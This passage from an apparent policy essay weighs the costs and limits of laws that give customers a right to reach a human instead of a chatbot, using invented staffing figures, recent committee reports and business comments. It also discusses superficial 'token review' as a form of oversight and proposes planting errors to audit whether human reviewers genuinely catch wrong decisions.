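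Suppose, using invented figures, that a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold has a million chats a month, 2 per cent of customers ask for a person, and each conversation takes ten minutes of an agent who costs $30 an hour. The agents would cost $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, about 0.24 per cent of revenue. If 10 per cent asked because reaching a person was easy, the cost would be $6 million a year. Keeping spare staff for busy hours would add to both figures. The cost depends mostly on how many customers would ask if asking were easy, and a company that has hidden the option does not know that number.

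Some of those requests will be needless. A customer can waste staff time by insisting on a person just to learn a shop's opening hours, because the law sets no threshold for escalation. But customers sometimes know things about their case that the system does not. In *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges that chatbots answer routine questions quickly and cheaply, and says endless automated replies do harm in sensitive or urgent matters such as disputed debts and healthcare. That is a good argument for a right to reach a person in those matters, but a weaker one for a right that covers everything a large shop sells. California's exemption for hospitals excludes many of the healthcare cases the committee had in mind.

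Supporters and opponents of the bill both have a clear stake in it. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists a union, District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, as the bill's sponsor, and bankers' and technology associations among its opponents.

In Colorado, businesses are making a similar complaint about draft rules that include "meaningful human review" of automated decisions. Crenshaw (2026) writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the state has published no quantitative estimate of the costs. The Chamber wants an estimate and at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The request for an estimate is fair, but judging the rules also requires knowing how many handoffs are missed and how much harm each one does. A sampling audit of companies' records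 would provide that information.

### The objection from token review

Critics of human oversight worry instead that the law will put someone in place who can't oversee the system effectively. Passi and Singh call oversight nominal when someone has a pause button or an approval prompt but cannot tell what the system has done or when to intervene. A legal duty to provide a person could create more of these "moral crumple zones", because it gives organisations a reason to hire the cheapest person who meets the legal requirement.

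California's law is open to this objection, and the New York proposal, as Brinsa describes it, seems to be too. The European rules are less exposed. Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, visibility into what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. Article 14 lists closely matching abilities. But an organisation can have training certificates and a working stop button but give each reviewer only 40 seconds per case. Passi and Singh therefore also want whoever deploys the system to provide time and expertise, and to guarantee access to incident records and independent review.

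An auditor can test for token review by planting errors. Suppose an office places 50 wrong decisions among its caseworkers' ordinary files. If the caseworkers stop 45, the review is real. If they stop five, the review is a formality, and the office should give them more time or fewer files before it concludes that people cannot do the job. This test gives a clearer answer than counting how often reviewers disagree with the system, a figure as ambiguous as the 97 per cent approval rate among Claude Code's users.
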